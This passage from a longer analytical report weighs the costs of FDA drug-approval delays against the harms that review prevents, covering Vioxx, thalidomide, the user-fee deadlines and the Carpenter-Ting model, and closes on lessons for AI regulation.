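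An average can hide a blockage in one part of the agency. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman this was largely because one official distrusted the drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. Approvals resumed after managers reorganised the agency. Critics in Congress and associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said the FDA had purged the people protecting the public.

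Review times also exclude the time spent on trials. Wardell found that in 1976 a successful drug took nearly nine years to get from the first request for human trials to approval, and review took only about two and a half of those years.

Some of the delay comes before trials begin. In 1969 the company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevented deaths in people who had already had a heart attack. According to Wardell, an FDA reviewer asked for more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin, and Squibb gave up. Five years later, the government began its own $16 million study of the same question. This delay would not appear in a table of review times, because Squibb never submitted an application.

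### Approval and use

A year's delay in approval doesn't necessarily delay the benefit to patients by a year. Doctors may ignore a new drug for a long time. Drugs for high blood pressure came into use in the 1950s, but in the early 1960s only about 12% of Americans with the condition had it under control with treatment. The figure reached 45% or more after a public education campaign in the 1970s. Approving those drugs a year earlier would have saved some lives, but probably far fewer than the drugs later saved in a year.

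Use can also come before approval, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. They were using the anaesthetic lidocaine for disturbed heart rhythms years before the FDA accepted that use in 1971. They could also have given propranolol to heart attack patients while timolol was unavailable. But the manufacturer cannot advertise an unapproved use or give instructions for it, and doctors may worry about being sued if they prescribe the drug that way. How much approval speeds up use therefore varies from drug to drug.

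This makes it difficult to interpret the best-known general estimate of the harm from delay. Gieringer looked at diseases for which new drugs had helped reduce deaths between 1950 and 1977, and asked experts how much of the improvement was due to the drugs. He calculated that if all those benefits had come a year later, 37,000 to 76,000 more Americans would have died per decade. He warned that this could be too high, because benefits don't always follow approval, but it also leaves out nonfatal illness. Most of the drugs had arrived before 1962, when the FDA was still quick. His figure is therefore an estimate of how many deaths a year's delay could cause when medicine is advancing quickly, rather than how many the FDA's delays caused.

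### Drugs that never arrived

Researchers can measure how late a drug arrived by comparing two dates, but they can't do this for a drug that nobody developed. Nor can they look up which patients it would have helped or what side effects it would have had. A company that abandoned a molecule may have done so because trials were too expensive, or because it found that the drug didn't work or that a rival had a better one.

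The evidence on drug loss is therefore mostly about its likely causes. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. By the late 1970s, one estimate put the cost of bringing a new chemical entity to the American market at $54 million. Longer testing also used up patent life. The average new drug had 13.8 years of patent protection left at approval in 1966 but 8.9 in 1977, so its maker had less time to earn back a larger investment.

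Wardell found an earlier warning sign in the number of new molecules that American companies first tested in people, which had generally declined since 1964 and may have dropped by as much as 40% between 1974 and 1976. Companies were also moving these first tests abroad, from about 10% of American molecules up to 1969 to perhaps 45% by the late 1970s. The drop in the total is harder to interpret than the move abroad, which is fairly good evidence that American rules were a burden, since a shortage of ideas would not make companies run their trials in Europe.

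Despite its faults, Peltzman's method remains the most direct way to count the missing drugs. Cross-country comparisons can't count them, because the American market is so large that when American rules lead companies to abandon a drug, it may be missing in every country.

### Mulligan and the COVID-19 vaccines

Mulligan, a Chicago economist, returned to Peltzman's question with two recent cases in which it was easier to see what patients were missing. The first was generic drugs, which are copies of drugs with expired patents. Doctors already know what these drugs do, so keeping a copy off the market protects patients much less than keeping out an unknown drug. Yet in 2015 the FDA took a median of 42 months to approve a generic. When a brand had one generic competitor, the copy was only 6% cheaper, but with two competitors the discount was 48%. After the FDA began prioritizing drugs with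 few competitors in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Mulligan estimated that easier entry between 2012 and 2020 was worth about 1% of what the drugs had earned under patent, even after allowing for weaker incentives to invent new ones.

The second case was the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had made a batch for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The vaccines arrived much sooner than most experts had expected, and Mulligan asked what the United States would have lost if they had taken another six months.

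His simpler calculation counts only deaths. He assumed that COVID-19 would kill 500,000 Americans a year and that the vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths. He valued each death at $2.1 million, well below the usual $10 million or so, because the people who died were mostly old or ill and had lost about four years of healthy life on average. Six months of delay then costs

0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million ≈ $0.47 trillion

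But people were also staying at home to avoid infection, which was expensive too. Mulligan had estimated that a full shutdown of non-essential activity would cost $4.3 trillion over six months and reduce private production by about 25%. A six-month delay would cost about $0.5 trillion in lost activity if a vaccine raised production by 3%, and $1.7 trillion if it raised production by 10%. The extra deaths brought the total to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion.

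Mulligan assumes the six months and invites readers to scale the result up or down. Most of 2020 went into trials and preparing to manufacture, so the figure is not the cost of the FDA's review. The government also spent $20 billion on a programme that paid for development and bought doses in advance, so lighter regulation was not the only reason for the speed. And the calculation is about vaccines that worked. A regulator who had released them in the spring would not have known that they did, and if one had failed, people might have refused the next. Mulligan names damage to the FDA's reputation as a harm he did not measure. Still, a month's delay does so much harm in a pandemic that a normal review schedule would be very hard to defend.

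Mulligan's most original point is that people turn to alternatives while they wait for approval, some of which do harm. The FDA can forbid a vaccine until there is proof that it works, but it has no say over school closures, which started without such proof and did children a lot of harm. One in five American adults put off medical care for serious problems because they feared infection. Shops could sell thermometers to detect a fever while better tests awaited approval. Mulligan also gives the example of the painkiller OxyContin, which was replaced in 2010 by a version that was harder to crush. Several studies found that many users switched to heroin and later to illegal fentanyl.

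The benefit of keeping a product off the market therefore depends on what people use instead, which may be worse. Mulligan probably overextends this argument when he applies it to school closures. Most American states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day a volunteer received the first trial dose of Moderna's vaccine, so no regulator could have prevented the first closures. His argument is stronger for the following winter, when many school districts would not reopen until their teachers were vaccinated.

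### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The old lag has reversed for most new drugs. About two-thirds of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2023 and 2024 had not yet been approved in any other country. The agency now aims to decide within about eight months of receiving a priority application and twelve months of receiving a standard one.

In the spring of 2025 the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said drug reviewers would keep theirs, but reviewers rely on other staff. That June the FDA told KalVista, which had developed a pill for a rare swelling disorder, that it would miss the deadline for its decision because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the pill in early July, a few weeks late. One case can't show that the cuts slowed reviews in general, and this delay was far shorter than those of the 1970s. In June the agency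 also announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision in one to two months.

A change in the evidence the FDA requires could save much more time. In February 2026 its leaders said that one well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence, instead of the traditional two trials, would normally be enough for approval. Wardell had criticized the two-trial rule in 1979. A single study at 14 clinics had shown that the drug arabinoside-A cut deaths from a viral brain infection from 70% to under 30%, and a second trial would have meant giving more dying patients a placebo. The FDA got around the rule in that case, and it has since accepted single trials for many cancers and rare diseases, so the new policy matters most for common conditions.

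Skipping a second trial can save years, but it removes a strong check. At the usual 2.5% significance threshold, a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing one trial and a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. How much of that protection the FDA gives up will depend on what it accepts as confirmatory evidence.

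## Comparing what faster review saved with what it let through

Under the user-fee deadlines of 1992, the FDA made decisions sooner, while the trials it required stayed much the same. Researchers have since been able to follow hundreds of drugs approved on the new timetable, which makes the deadlines the best available test of the trade-off between speed and safety. The test is limited because it compares slower review with faster review, and the FDA kept its veto throughout.

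The agency can meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending a letter that rejects it or lists what the company must fix first. The agency's main drug centre also grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly because of the fees. So the 1992 law could have made reviews worse by rushing them or better by paying for more staff, and the studies below mostly measure the two effects together.

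### How much time the deadlines saved

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) is the most thorough attempt to weigh the gains from faster review against the harm. It starts with 662 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2002. Approval took an average of 33.6 months from application in 1979–86 and 28.2 in 1987–92. The average then fell to 18.6 months under the first user-fee law and 16.1 under its successor, which ran from 1997 to 2002.

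Approvals were already getting quicker, so the law can't explain the whole drop. The economists fitted an equation that predicts a drug's approval time from its year of submission, the disease it treats, whether it had priority status and several other features, and they allowed the yearly trend to change after 1992. Approval times had been falling by about 1.7% a year, and the decline sped up to 9–10% a year under the first law and about 5% under the second. The economists then estimated how long each drug would have taken without the deadlines by continuing the old trend in the same equation.

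If anything else sped up the FDA after 1992, this method attributes that gain to the deadlines too. Congress created other shortcuts in those years, and *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that over a quarter of new drugs approved since 1997 had a separate "fast-track" status. Philipson and his co-authors left this status out of their equation. They thought it made little difference because few drugs in their sample had it and it didn't seem to shorten reviews by much.

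### From months to life-years

To value the time saved, the study used American sales figures for 284 drugs from 1998 to 2002 and filled in the other years from a typical 15-year sales curve. To estimate sales without the deadlines, it delayed each drug's whole curve by the time the deadlines had saved. It discounted both versions to 1992 at 3% a year, so a dollar counts for about 3% less with each year it is postponed. Sales came to $1,149 billion with the deadlines and $1,134 billion without them. After production costs and the fees themselves, companies were $11 billion better off.

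Patients also gain if a drug is worth more to them than they pay for it. Sales figures don't show how much more, so the economists worked out a low case and a high case. In the low case, companies charge each buyer the most they would pay, and buyers gain nothing until the patent expires and cheap copies go on sale. In the high case, companies charge everyone the same price, and buyers gain half as much as the company while the patent lasts.

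| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to companies | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Gain to patients under patent | $0 | $5 billion |
| Gain to patients after the patent | $7 billion | $14 billion |
| Total, before rounding of the parts | $18 billion | $31 billion |
| Life-years, at $100,000 each | 180,000 | 310,000 |
| Life-years, at $300,000 each | 60,000 | 103,000 |

The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowers the bottom of the range to $14 billion, or 140,000 life-years. In both versions, the life-years are converted from dollars rather than counted from patients who lived longer because a drug came early.

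The gain is surprisingly small, only a little over 1% of total sales. At 3% interest, that is equivalent to getting the sales about five months earlier, which is roughly how much time the deadlines saved if we weight drugs by their sales. In this model, a late drug still earns all its sales, five months later. But a patient who dies during those five months never gets the treatment. If a drug would help the same number of people every month for ten years, until something better replaced it, a five-month delay would permanently lose about 4% of its benefit, so the estimate is too low for drugs like that.

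Other features of the sales-based estimate inflate the benefit of faster review. If a new drug does little more than replace an old one, its sales exaggerate what patients gained from having it sooner. Patients who don't know a drug is dangerous will pay for it as readily as for a safe one, so its sales count as a benefit until the company withdraws it.

### The harm from withdrawn drugs

By 2005, companies had withdrawn nine of the drugs submitted under the first two user-fee laws for safety reasons. Philipson and colleagues counted the deaths recorded for each drug in the FDA's adverse event database, to which doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects. To estimate the years of life lost, they subtracted each person's age at death from the age that person could have expected to reach. The total was 3,252 deaths and about 56,000 lost life-years. Vioxx, the painkiller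 that Merck withdrew in 2004, accounted for 1,349 of the deaths and 21,815 of the life-years.

They called 56,000 an "extreme upper bound" because they had made every assumption they could think of that would count against the deadlines. They assumed that a slower FDA would have refused all nine drugs, that none of the nine helped any patient, and that everyone who died would otherwise have had a normal lifespan. The gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years was still three to six times the loss.

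That comfortable margin depends on valuing a life-year at $100,000. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimate a gain of $18–31 billion and a loss of at most $5.6–16.6 billion. At $300,000 per life-year, that gain equals only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, while the number lost to the withdrawn drugs stays at 56,000. The worst case for the deadlines is therefore close to break-even, even if the death reports are complete.

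They also checked whether withdrawals became more common after 1992. Companies withdrew 2–3% of new drugs both before and after, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they admitted that with so few withdrawals, the data could hardly have revealed a difference if there was one.

### Vioxx recalculated

In 2024 Samuel DeCanio repeated the calculation with different data for a single drug. The FDA warns against using its database to estimate how often a side effect occurs, because the database contains only what someone chose to report. For some types of drug, about 94% of side effects go unreported. Underreporting was probably especially bad for Vioxx. A doctor who sees a rare kind of liver failure may suspect a new pill, but heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis, so few doctors would have thought to report one.

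DeCanio used a 2005 study by David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and several colleagues. They used the records of Californians insured by Kaiser Permanente to compare heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and patients on similar painkillers. They then scaled up the difference to all Vioxx prescriptions in the United States.

| Step | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks caused by Vioxx | 88,000 | 140,000 |
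| Deaths, at 44% of heart attacks | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost, at 16.2 per death | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Value of a life-year | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Discount rate | 9% | 3% |
| Cost of Vioxx in 1992 dollars | $32 billion | $232 billion |
| Net loss after a gain of $31 billion | $1 billion | $201 billion |

So a gain of $14–31 billion becomes a loss of $1–201 billion. DeCanio subtracts the largest estimate of the gain, $31 billion, to get both ends of the loss range, which favours the deadlines. Subtracting $14 billion instead would raise the highest loss to $218 billion.

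The $1 billion figure is sensitive to its assumptions, though. Philipson and colleagues dated the average Vioxx death to 2001. Discounting the low estimate at 9% from 2001 back to 1992 reduces the cost of Vioxx from $32 billion to about $29 billion, which puts the deadlines $2 billion ahead. It also makes little sense to discount the harm at 9% and the gain at 3%. With 3% for both and $100,000 per life-year, Vioxx costs about $48–76 billion, against a gain of $14–31 billion. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the choice of discount rate, but it does depend on the number of deaths and on whether the deadlines caused them.

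People inside the FDA disputed the number of deaths. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, said they were "not real deaths" and came from a made-up mathematical model. Nobody can identify 38,720 particular people whom Vioxx killed, but any estimate of this kind has the same limit, because a heart attack caused by a pill looks like any other. A better objection is that Kaiser's patients may differ from other Americans in their health or in the doses they took, and scaling the Californian comparison up to the whole country magnifies any error in it.

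The figure of 16.2 years lost per death is also doubtful. DeCanio took it from the earlier study, which calculated it from the same incomplete database and assumed that the victims were otherwise as healthy as other people their age. People with arthritis and weak hearts probably had fewer years left. Even if we halve the figure, the loss from Vioxx would be between 314,000 and 499,000 life-years, more than the highest estimate of what the deadlines gained. Vioxx would be unimportant to the comparison only if the estimated number of deaths were also much too high.

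### Would a slower review have stopped Vioxx?

All of this counts against the deadlines only if the FDA would have refused Vioxx without them, and DeCanio leaves that question open. With the consistent 3% discounting, the deadlines did more harm than good if they raised the chance that Vioxx reached the market by more than a threshold somewhere between 18 and 64 percentage points, depending on which estimates of the gain and the deaths we use. Including the other eight withdrawn drugs would lower the threshold a little.

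Judging by the dates, the true figure was probably lower than that. Merck applied on 23 November 1998, and the FDA approved the drug in May 1999. If the review had taken five months longer, it would have ended in October. The first large trial to show a clear excess of heart attacks, Merck's own VIGOR study, didn't produce results until March 2000. The reviewer would therefore have had more time to consider the risks, but no new evidence from that trial.

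But with more time, a reviewer might have become worried enough to demand a longer trial before approval. DeCanio says that Merck already understood the risk by then, and the application may have contained hints of it. Even if Vioxx had still been approved, a slower review would have reduced the harm. The drug was on sale for a little over five years, so five months less would have prevented up to 8% of the harm, or about 3,000 to 5,000 deaths on Graham's figures. The real number would be smaller because sales were lower at the start.

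Judging by these dates, the deadlines probably didn't cause the Vioxx disaster, though they may have made it somewhat more likely.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

If deadlines lead the FDA to rush decisions, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems than others. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the study of an FDA for AI, tested this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. About 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with 3% of the others.

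The FDA said its own records didn't match theirs. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, denied that the deadlines affected safety. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes her as saying that the FDA "won't approve a drug if we're not ready". Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, sent the journal a list of errors.

Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. He put his data online with a 151-page memo. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The link remained, but those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of disputed cases can change the result a good deal.

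*News Briefs*, a summary for clinicians, reports that drugs that missed the deadline did better than those approved just before it, which fits the idea that the FDA rushed to meet the deadline. If the last-minute approvals were worse only because easy cases finish early and leave the difficult ones, drugs that missed the deadline should have done at least as badly, because they were presumably more difficult still. *News Briefs* also lists four dangerous drugs that the FDA approved at the deadline: Vioxx, the similar painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. Those four account for 92% of the deaths that Philipson and his co-authors counted for all nine withdrawn drugs.

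In a longer study in 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues began by showing that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals, using data on 1,034 drugs going back to 1950. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still waiting in its sixth month was eight times as likely to be approved that month as one waiting in its fourth. By the eighth month, that likelihood had fallen twelvefold. There was no such peak in approvals for drugs submitted before 1992, and when the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, their peak moved with it.

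The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and adjusted for the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are so rare. Its standard error implies that values from about 1.5 to 32 would fit the data.

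Carpenter and colleagues suspect the cause lies in the last stage of a review, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for this work. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an expert committee. If they are right, some of the harm came from poor warnings on drugs that deserved approval, and a slower review would have produced a better label rather than a refusal.

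Nardinelli was not persuaded. *Time Enough for Safety*, which he wrote with Schick and Lanthier, reports several clear errors in the new data and some obvious factors that the analysis left out. After they corrected both, the link was no longer statistically significant, and it changed with the details of the method. The FDA has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check a list of errors in a dataset. With so few withdrawals in the sample, though, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that haste does no harm. I still expect some effect from a rush this visible in the approval dates, but nobody has measured its size reliably.

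Even a solid result would not show whether the deadlines were worthwhile, because it compares drugs approved at different times relative to the same deadlines and leaves out the patients who got good drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### Counting side effects instead of withdrawals

Reports of serious side effects are much more common than withdrawals, so they offer more data. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, counted reports of serious reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, adjusting for how widely each drug was used, how ill its patients were and how novel it was. Drugs reviewed faster had more reports of serious reactions. User fees made little difference once she adjusted for review speed, which suggests that the added risk came from faster review rather than from industry funding.

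Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and came to a different conclusion. Novel drugs had more serious reactions, but faster review by itself did not seem to add any. They also accounted for how long a drug had been sold abroad before it reached the United States, since foreign use may already have revealed its dangers.

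These two studies cover nearly the same years and reach different results mainly because they adjust for different things. The FDA reviews a drug quickly when it is new and the patients are very ill, and such drugs would probably have more side effects however long the review took. Both studies also rely on the reporting system that missed most of the Vioxx deaths. Two other uses of that system show how little we can learn from it. Philipson and his co-authors found 3,252 reported deaths for nine withdrawn drugs, while Carpenter and colleagues estimated from reports that each withdrawal was associated with 29,741 extra deaths. Carpenter and colleagues warned that their figure was only suggestive, and the gap is so wide that it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

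Comparing the years before and after 1992 doesn't settle whether faster review made new drugs less safe. Wolfe (2014), in the *BMJ*, pointed to research showing that black-box warnings and safety withdrawals had become more common since user fees began. But regulators also got better at finding problems and quicker to warn about them, so a rise in warnings doesn't necessarily mean the drugs were more dangerous.

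### When one error outweighs hundreds of good decisions

Very few approvals end in withdrawal. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* followed 560 new drugs for a median of 12 years. The FDA took some safety action on 23% of them, usually a warning. Only 1.4% left the market for safety reasons, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Most withdrawn drugs did limited damage because few people took them or the problem came to light within about a year. Vioxx was so harmful because its risk was hidden and an enormous number of patients took it.

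By the 2005 estimates, the deadlines produced a gain of $62 million to $109 million per drug. If Vioxx cost $48 billion, the lower of the two figures at a 3% discount rate, it cancelled the gain from between 440 and 780 drugs. The 284 drugs with sales data came from about ten years of approvals, so at that pace the FDA would need 15 to 27 years to offset one such loss. By this measure, faster review is worthwhile only if it causes an additional loss of that size less often than that.

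Ten years of data can't answer this. Suppose faster review causes one extra disaster of this size in every 450 drugs. A sample of 284 drugs would then have about a 53% chance of containing none. An economist studying such a sample would find a steady gain on nearly every drug and a few minor withdrawals, and would conclude that the benefits of faster review outweighed its harms. Another economist, whose sample happened to include the disaster, would conclude the opposite, even though both had calculated correctly.

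A larger sample of ordinary drugs would make the average gain more precise, but we would still learn little about how often disasters happen, and that frequency determines whether the net effect is positive or negative. The formula for the value of an approval system has the same problem, because it represents the harm from a dangerous product as a single average, L. If most of that average comes from one product in several hundred, a regulator can have an excellent record for a decade without anyone knowing whether its reviews are too fast. Researchers can learn more by studying the rare failures one at a time, as with the dates of the Vioxx review, and asking what the agency knew and what a few more months would have added.

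## Counting the harm that refusal and required testing prevented

Researchers could estimate the deaths from Vioxx because people took it. If the FDA had refused the drug, those deaths would not have happened, and nobody could have counted how many the refusal had prevented. To credit a regulator with preventing harm, we have to estimate what a product would have done to people who never used it. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as a country that allowed the product or a trial that revealed the danger before sale.

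### Thalidomide in the United States

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. In recollections the FDA later published, she says her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

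Under the 1938 law, Merrell could start selling thalidomide after 60 days unless the agency objected. To refuse the drug outright, Kelsey had to show that it was unsafe, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, and she had no evidence that it was. But she could stop the 60-day period by declaring the application incomplete and listing its faults, which she did on 10 November 1960. A chemist had found mistakes in the translations from German. A pharmacologist had noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so it might have seemed harmless only because little of it entered their bodies. Kelsey herself thought the human studies were too weak to support the company's claims.

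Merrell sent more studies, and Kelsey rejected those as well. The review period restarted several times, an FDA historian says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Early in 1961, Kelsey read in the *British Medical Journal* that long-term users were developing nerve damage in their hands and feet, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). She then also asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

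In late November 1961 Grünenthal told Merrell that it was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany because of suspected birth defects, and Merrell told Kelsey the next day. Merrell did not withdraw its American application until March 1962, and the FDA never formally refused it. The agency held up the application for 18 months by asking for better evidence, and in that time doctors in other countries discovered the danger.

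Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia. The number of American babies the FDA saved is harder to estimate. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who investigated in Europe in early 1962, estimated 6,000 cases in Germany. The United States had a little over three times West Germany's population, so equally heavy use for the same four years would have harmed about 19,000 children. But Merrell could not have started selling until November 1960, only a year before the German withdrawal. German cases had risen steeply from year to year, so a single year of American sales might have harmed from a few hundred to several thousand children. The number would also have depended on how quickly Merrell stopped selling after the news from Germany. In Canada, stopping sales took more than three months and a request from the regulator.

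The FDA could stop Merrell from selling thalidomide, but the company could still give it to doctors because testing drugs on people did not yet require the agency's permission. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* gives the FDA's count of pregnant patients as 624. According to the same magazine's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, Merrell wrote to only 37 of the doctors when the danger emerged.

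The FDA recognised 17 babies harmed by thalidomide in the United States, and in about half of those cases the drug had come from abroad. The writer Jennifer Vanderbes has found about 100 people still living whom she considers survivors. Most can't prove it, because many doctors kept no record of who had received the tablets.

### The efficacy rule and thalidomide

Congress passed the 1962 amendments because of thalidomide, but their best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the disaster. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that thalidomide did work as a sedative. The FDA already had the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting his bill for other reasons, including high drug prices. The article also quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide could have been approved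 even under the new law, because tests on the usual laboratory rodents would not have revealed the birth defects.

This objection is largely right about the efficacy rule. Peltzman blamed the 1962 law for the missing drugs, but Kelsey was using the 1938 law, so we can't count the babies saved under the earlier law as a benefit that offsets the losses from the later one.

But besides requiring proof of efficacy, the reforms ended automatic approval after 60 days, which had protected the public only if an official objected in time. New rules in 1963 required companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before testing a drug on people, and to report serious side effects immediately. Doctors also had to get patients' consent. These rules would probably have prevented much of the harm from Merrell's giveaway.

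The Cato article also attributes the delay to disorganisation. It reports a former colleague's claim that Kelsey had lost part of the application and kept asking for more information to hide this. The claim is weak evidence, because the colleague said he had worked with her at a drug company after her career at the FDA, but she stayed at the agency until she was 90. Her two fellow reviewers also found faults in the application.

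The article's claim that patients abroad served as an early warning is better supported. The FDA's delay prevented so much harm because other countries had already approved the drug. If every regulator had waited for the others, none would have learned about the birth defects this way.

### Drugs that failed in late trials

A large trial can expose a danger before any country approves a product. In 2017 the FDA published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results*, on drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked promising in mid-stage trials. In the larger trials that followed, 14 did not work as hoped, one was unsafe, and seven failed on both counts. Two of the 22 made the problem they were meant to prevent more common.

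One of the cases was torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, which gave doctors reason to expect fewer heart attacks. Pfizer ran a trial of about 15,000 people and stopped it in December 2006, when it became clear that more people were dying on the drug. The final count was 93 deaths among those taking torcetrapib and 59 in a comparison group of the same size.

With a trial like this, we can at least estimate the harm that testing prevented. There were 34 extra deaths among roughly 7,500 people over about 18 months, or three per thousand per year. A million users is an invented number, but a modest one for a heart drug. At that scale, torcetrapib would have killed about 3,000 people a year, and doctors would have had trouble noticing the extra deaths, as they did with Vioxx.

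The FDA's share of the credit for this is less clear. Pfizer ran the trial and stopped it, and fear of lawsuits might have led it to run a similar trial without a regulator. The FDA also chose its 22 cases to show why large trials matter, so we can't tell from them how often a late-stage trial prevents a disaster. They do show that experts and companies can be badly wrong about a product after several years of testing.

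### Drugs that other countries sold first

Rimonabant, a weight-loss drug from Sanofi, is a clearer case of a regulator's caution preventing harm. Europe approved it in June 2006. A year later, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14–0 against it because of psychiatric side effects, including suicidal thoughts, and Sanofi withdrew its American application. Europe suspended sales in October 2008. In a trial of nearly 19,000 people, 2.5% of those on rimonabant had serious psychiatric side effects, compared with 1.3% of those on a placebo. So for every thousand Americans who would have taken the drug, the FDA's caution prevented serious psychiatric side effects in about 12, although the group also missed out on some weight loss.

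Practolol, the beta blocker that injured patients in Britain, is another example, but Wardell believed it would have saved far more Americans than it harmed. Cases like these are too few to produce a reliable total. Carpenter and Ting point out in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) that the United States eventually approves most drugs that other countries approve. They looked for a way to count false refusals and gave up, because almost no drugs were refused in the United States and then did well elsewhere.

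### Products that companies never submit

Most drugs tested on people never reach the FDA as an application, so the agency has no chance to refuse them. Carpenter and Ting had usable records for 16,723 such drugs, and companies had applied for approval of only 2,789 (16.7%). Companies had dropped the rest or left their development unresolved. Some of those drugs were dangerous or useless, and others were good but too expensive to test.

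Carpenter and Ting model how a regulator's veto affects what companies submit. A company knows more than the regulator about how good its product is. It can run a public test, submit the product or drop it, and both testing and submitting cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the company. A strong product needs one successful test to meet that standard and a weaker one needs two, but the regulator can't tell which kind it is reviewing.

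If the regulator approved everything with one success, every company with one success would submit. So it sometimes refuses such products, just often enough that companies with weaker products gain little by submitting. Companies with the worst products don't submit them because they expect a refusal. Companies with products slightly below the standard still submit, and the regulator approves some of them. Because the regulator doesn't know what the company knows, it makes both kinds of error even when it does its job as well as it can.

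The model also predicts where the errors will occur:

| | After short testing | After long testing |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals are more common among | larger companies | smaller companies |
| False refusals are more common among | smaller companies | larger companies |

The pattern reverses because the regulator treats a company's willingness to pay for tests as a sign of confidence in its product. Testing is expensive for a small company, so one that submits early may be trying to avoid another test that its product would fail, and the regulator refuses it more often. But a small company that has paid for a long series of tests probably believes in its product, so the regulator is more willing to approve it and approves more products by mistake.

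Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about false approvals on two sets of drugs. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they measured how much the safety warnings had grown since approval. For 1,071 later drugs, they checked whether other rich countries had withdrawn them. Among experienced companies with long testing periods, more experience went with fewer signs of error in both sets, as predicted. The evidence on short testing periods was mixed, and one of the short-testing samples had only 18 drugs.

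They also found some evidence that faster approvals coincided with fewer false approvals, the opposite of what critics of the user-fee deadlines feared. That result was statistically significant for only one of their measures, and it could reflect other changes in the same years, such as better ways to detect dangerous drugs.

The formula for V, the value of an approval system, counts only products that reach the regulator, so it leaves out the system's effect on what companies submit. In the earlier losing example, with B at 100 and L at 150, the system had a value of −2 per product submitted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for every 20 products they submit, companies drop one dangerous product because they expect a refusal. That prevents harm worth 7.5 per product submitted and raises V to +5.5. If they also drop one good product for every 20, V falls to +0.5, and if they drop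 two, it falls to −4.5. The system's value can therefore depend mostly on products the regulator never sees, so a regulator that refuses almost nothing may be useless or very effective.

### Evidence and trust

Required trials also produce knowledge that companies otherwise have little reason to fund. If a company proves that a type of drug is useless, its rivals save money and its own product loses its market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who says people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute sees this as a powerful lesson for AI, where developers also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves.

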